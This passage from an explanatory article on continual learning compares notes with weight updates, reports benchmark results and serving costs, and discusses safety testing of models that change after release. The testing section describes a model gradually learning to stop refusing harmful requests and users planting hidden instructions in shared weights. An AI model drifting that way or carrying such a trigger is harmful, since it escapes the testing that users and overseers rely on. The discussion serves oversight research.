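Other companies are working on the same problem. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose main business involves learning from use, whether through notes, revised instructions or new weights. It predicts that regular weight updates will succeed first where valuable work is plentiful and feedback is clear, conditions that fit Cursor well. The largest general-purpose models seemed further from this in January 2026, when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had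 not yet reached frontier models.

### Could good notes be enough?

If a frozen model can learn whatever it needs from text, developers have little reason to update its weights between releases. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and some models now accept more than a million tokens. Retrieval lets a model use much larger collections of text. Developers can also train agents to manage their own context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes one such method, Context-Folding, in which an agent works on a subtask separately and keeps only a summary of the result, so it needs about a tenth as much active context.

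However, a model has to read its notes again in every session. If a company puts a 50,000-token handbook into 10,000 sessions a day, the model reads 500 million tokens a day from the handbook alone. Developers can reduce this computation by saving some intermediate calculations, but the handbook still takes up room in the context window.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel says he thinks notes will not be enough for an AI to do a whole job as well as a person. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each student reads any notes left by earlier students, tries to play, and writes down what she learned for the next. Patel argues that no set of notes, however long the line, would let a later student play well at the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to go into the player's brain. He expects the same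 of many skills that AI systems need at work.

The argument is strong for skills that people cannot put into words. However, the students in the example are beginners, while a model's pretraining has already covered an enormous range of tasks. An experienced saxophonist could learn a lot from written notes on an unfamiliar piece. Whether notes are enough for a job therefore depends on how much of it resembles learning a new piece rather than learning the instrument.

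In tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, notes accounted for most of a model's improvement when it was learning a particular environment, but the tests do not show whether the same is true for harder skills.

### Measuring what experience adds

A strong model can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from earlier tasks, and in the other it starts each task fresh. The gain is the difference between the two average scores, divided by the largest improvement available:

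gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%.

The benchmark covers six fields: software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. The tasks in each field share some hidden structure that a system can discover only by working on them. In the database test, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables and columns have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the benchmark's designers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

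Asawa and colleagues tested several ways for a model to retain experience without changing its weights. The simplest keeps the whole history in the context window. Another has the model write and revise its own notes in a notepad. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook after each task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarises its history when the history grows too long.

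| How the system keeps experience | Model | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Whole history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13.30 |
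| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Whole history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Every system in the table learned something, but even the best achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. The results only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the whole history clearly beat ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched it. The notepad did worse than the whole history with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The margins of error are wide, such as 9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with its whole history.

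The test favours keeping the full history because it is short. Each sequence has only tens of tasks, so much of the history still fits in the context window. After a year of work, the history would no longer fit, and the system would have to summarise it or select parts to keep.

A gain of 100% is not always a realistic target. In the radio test, an agent reports after each of 90 scans which channels are in use. The scoring includes channels that hardly transmit until later, so even an ideal learner would lose points on the early scans.

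### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Asawa and colleagues found that the systems often failed because they formed wrong beliefs early and struggled to change them, even when feedback showed that their answers were incorrect. Systems with frozen weights therefore still face the third test of revisability, which is giving up what new information contradicts. A developer can delete an outdated note, but somebody first has to recognise that it is outdated.

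The results also varied widely by field. Claude Code gained 65.1% in sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database. In the disease studies, no system found the hidden structure, although experts had judged that it could be learned. Coincidental patterns in the data apparently misled the systems.

Asawa and colleagues split each gain into stability and plasticity. They measured stability on the first task after the environment changed, when a system could rely only on older experience, and plasticity on the tasks that followed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and systems that kept the whole history adapted faster. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its whole history, showed almost no stability. The conflict between retaining old knowledge and learning new information therefore occurs when systems store experience as text, as well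 as when their weights are updated.

Notes can also interfere with one another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent several recurring types of repair task over 12 rounds. When the agent used the same memory for every task, an instruction that helped with one type could hurt performance on another. Retrieving only the instructions learned on the same type of task raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816.

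When the comparison was repeated with the tasks in 27 random orders, separate memories beat a shared memory by 0.063 and beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055. The shared memory was slightly worse on average than never updating. Its instructions had all passed a test before the agent saved them, so the problem was where the agent applied them. The drawback of separate memories, as with separate adapters, is that the system has to recognise which type of task it is facing.

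In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues show how much the choice of tasks affects such results. They built controlled sequences of coding, research and language reasoning tasks in which later tasks could reuse partial solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones, and compared them with ordinary sequences that did not guarantee this. The ordinary sequences hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences showed clearer differences in how well each design learned.

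On ordinary sequences and on separate tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. Shu and colleagues conclude that memory designs need a better balance between learning and stable reuse. Their controlled sequences always include something to reuse, so a good score shows that an agent can reuse relevant experience, but a deployed agent must also recognize when its experience isn't relevant.

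### Newer models on connected assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October, tested newer models, again with frozen weights. It has 120 tasks written by people who work in fields such as finance, law and engineering. Each task has five connected assignments, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. In one task, the agent reviews possible upgrades to a computer chip's design, investigates a bug, adapts the fixes, checks their security and documents the faults for customers.

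The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the assignments with one attempt at each and 47.7% when it could retry after feedback on a failure. It completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks.

These scores measure the ability to do difficult work as well as the ability to learn from it. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. If it met each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 0.98²⁷ ≈ 58% of assignments. With feedback, it passed 86% of first assignments and then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of those it reached at each later stage. Its pass rate therefore did not decline steadily, although the tasks in which it reached later stages may have been easier.

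*Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating the effect of learning between tasks would require comparing these results with those of an agent whose notes are reset before each task. The benchmark does show that the software around a model matters a great deal. With feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in one agent program, Hermes-Agent, and 16.8% in another, OpenClaw. Memory is only one of the differences between the two programs, but developers clearly still have a lot to gain without changing a model.

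None of these benchmarks tests notes against updated weights, so they cannot confirm Patel's view that updating the weights is necessary. They do show that systems using the notes and histories available in 2026 perform well below what a good learner could achieve.

### Why separate weights for each user are expensive

Some obstacles would remain even if models learned perfectly. For example, running a separate set of weights for each user is expensive.

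To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If many requests use the same weights, the chip can read them once for all of the requests. Suppose reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds and the calculation takes another 0.01 milliseconds per request. A single request then occupies the chip for about 20 milliseconds per token. With 2,000 requests, reading the weights still takes 20 milliseconds and the calculations also take 20 milliseconds in total, so each token takes at most 0.02 milliseconds of chip time, a thousandth as much.

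Patel estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast piece that DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it processes more than 2,400 requests at once, and that serving a single user with separate weights might take at least a hundred times as much computing per token. The two figures are consistent. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. A single request therefore reads 37 billion weights per token, about 130 times the 0.28 billion or so that each request reads when 2,400 requests share all 671 billion.

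This would favour large organisations. A company whose employees and agents generate thousands of requests at once could run its own weights efficiently, but an individual could not. Adapters reduce the problem because users can share the original weights and each add only a small set of their own. Patel's estimate applies if what a model learns about a company does not fit into an adapter.

However, the extra cost comes from giving users different weights, not from changing the weights often. Cursor's users share each new version of Composer, so running it should cost about the same as running a frozen model. A developer could revise a shared model every day, paying only to train and test each version, and keep personal details in notes.

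### Testing a model that keeps changing

Safety testers usually examine one fixed version of a model and assume that users will get the same one. Regular updates make that assumption false. If a test takes two weeks and the developer releases a new version every five hours, the developer will have released 67 more versions by the time the test ends.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes one way a model could become less safe without an attack. Some users object when a coding assistant refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons. A model that learns from user satisfaction could learn that refusals are usually mistakes, and gradually stop refusing requests it should refuse. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues and by Betley and colleagues make this concern credible, because training on one subject changed how their models behaved on others.

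Users could also influence the weights deliberately. Patel asks how a developer would stop somebody from planting a hidden instruction in a model that learns from everyone. Such an instruction would be much harder to remove from the weights than from a collection of notes.

Frozen weights do not fully solve the testing problem. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish learning within a conversation, learning through stored notes and learning through the weights. All three can change a system's behaviour after release, and the first two can do so while the weights stay frozen, so the same model can behave differently for two users. Testers who examine only the release version will miss these differences. But with frozen weights, a developer can clear the notes and get back exactly the model that the testers examined.

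Testers could not retest a system after every change if it learned separately for each user. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that testers simulate long periods of use before a system's release, pausing at intervals to measure how its abilities and tendencies have changed. The testers would then use these measurements to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed system will change.

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge two reasons why simulations might fail to predict a system's behaviour. Small differences in experience might grow into large differences in behaviour, as small disturbances do in the weather, making it impossible to predict far ahead. A system might also settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which the simulations never reached. Nobody yet knows how serious either problem is. They recommend that developers check updates before accepting them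 and build in a way to pause or reverse learning. Cursor already does something similar with each new version.

Another proposal from Oxford would require a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from the version that testers approved. The rule needs a good measure of that distance. KL divergence is an obvious candidate, but it is only a rough guide to what a model has forgotten.

A developer might therefore choose to keep weights frozen even if updating them worked well. Fixed versions like Anthropic's also suit customers who want a model that behaves the same way from month to month. These reasons don't depend on pretraining. A system that learned everything from its own experience, as Sutton proposes, would be just as hard to certify while it kept learning, and just as expensive to run in a separate version for each user.

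### Commercial reasons to learn from use

Patel expects competition to push developers the other way. If a model improves through use, the company with the best model will attract the most work, and that work will make its model even better. Companies will also want to release models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it publicly in June. Patel points out that with such a delay, a company whose model learns from its users would lose four months of that learning.

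He also predicts that customers will find it harder to switch models. A programmer can now start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's, but replacing a model that had spent months learning how an organisation works would be more like dismissing an experienced employee. Developers could therefore charge more. They might also offer discounts to customers who let a model train on their work, or withhold their best models from customers who refuse. He expects models to become more varied as they learn from different experience.

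Patel concludes that governments should not yet commit to rules centred on a model's release. If they want safety checks, he suggests they inspect developers every month or quarter. Regular inspections would suit a model that changes daily, but they could miss a fault that appears and does harm between inspections. They would therefore work better alongside tests before release than in place of them.

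These predictions depend on learning from use becoming much more valuable than it has been so far. Cursor has published gains of 2% to 3% in how users respond to its model, which are useful, but a rival could match them with an ordinary new release.
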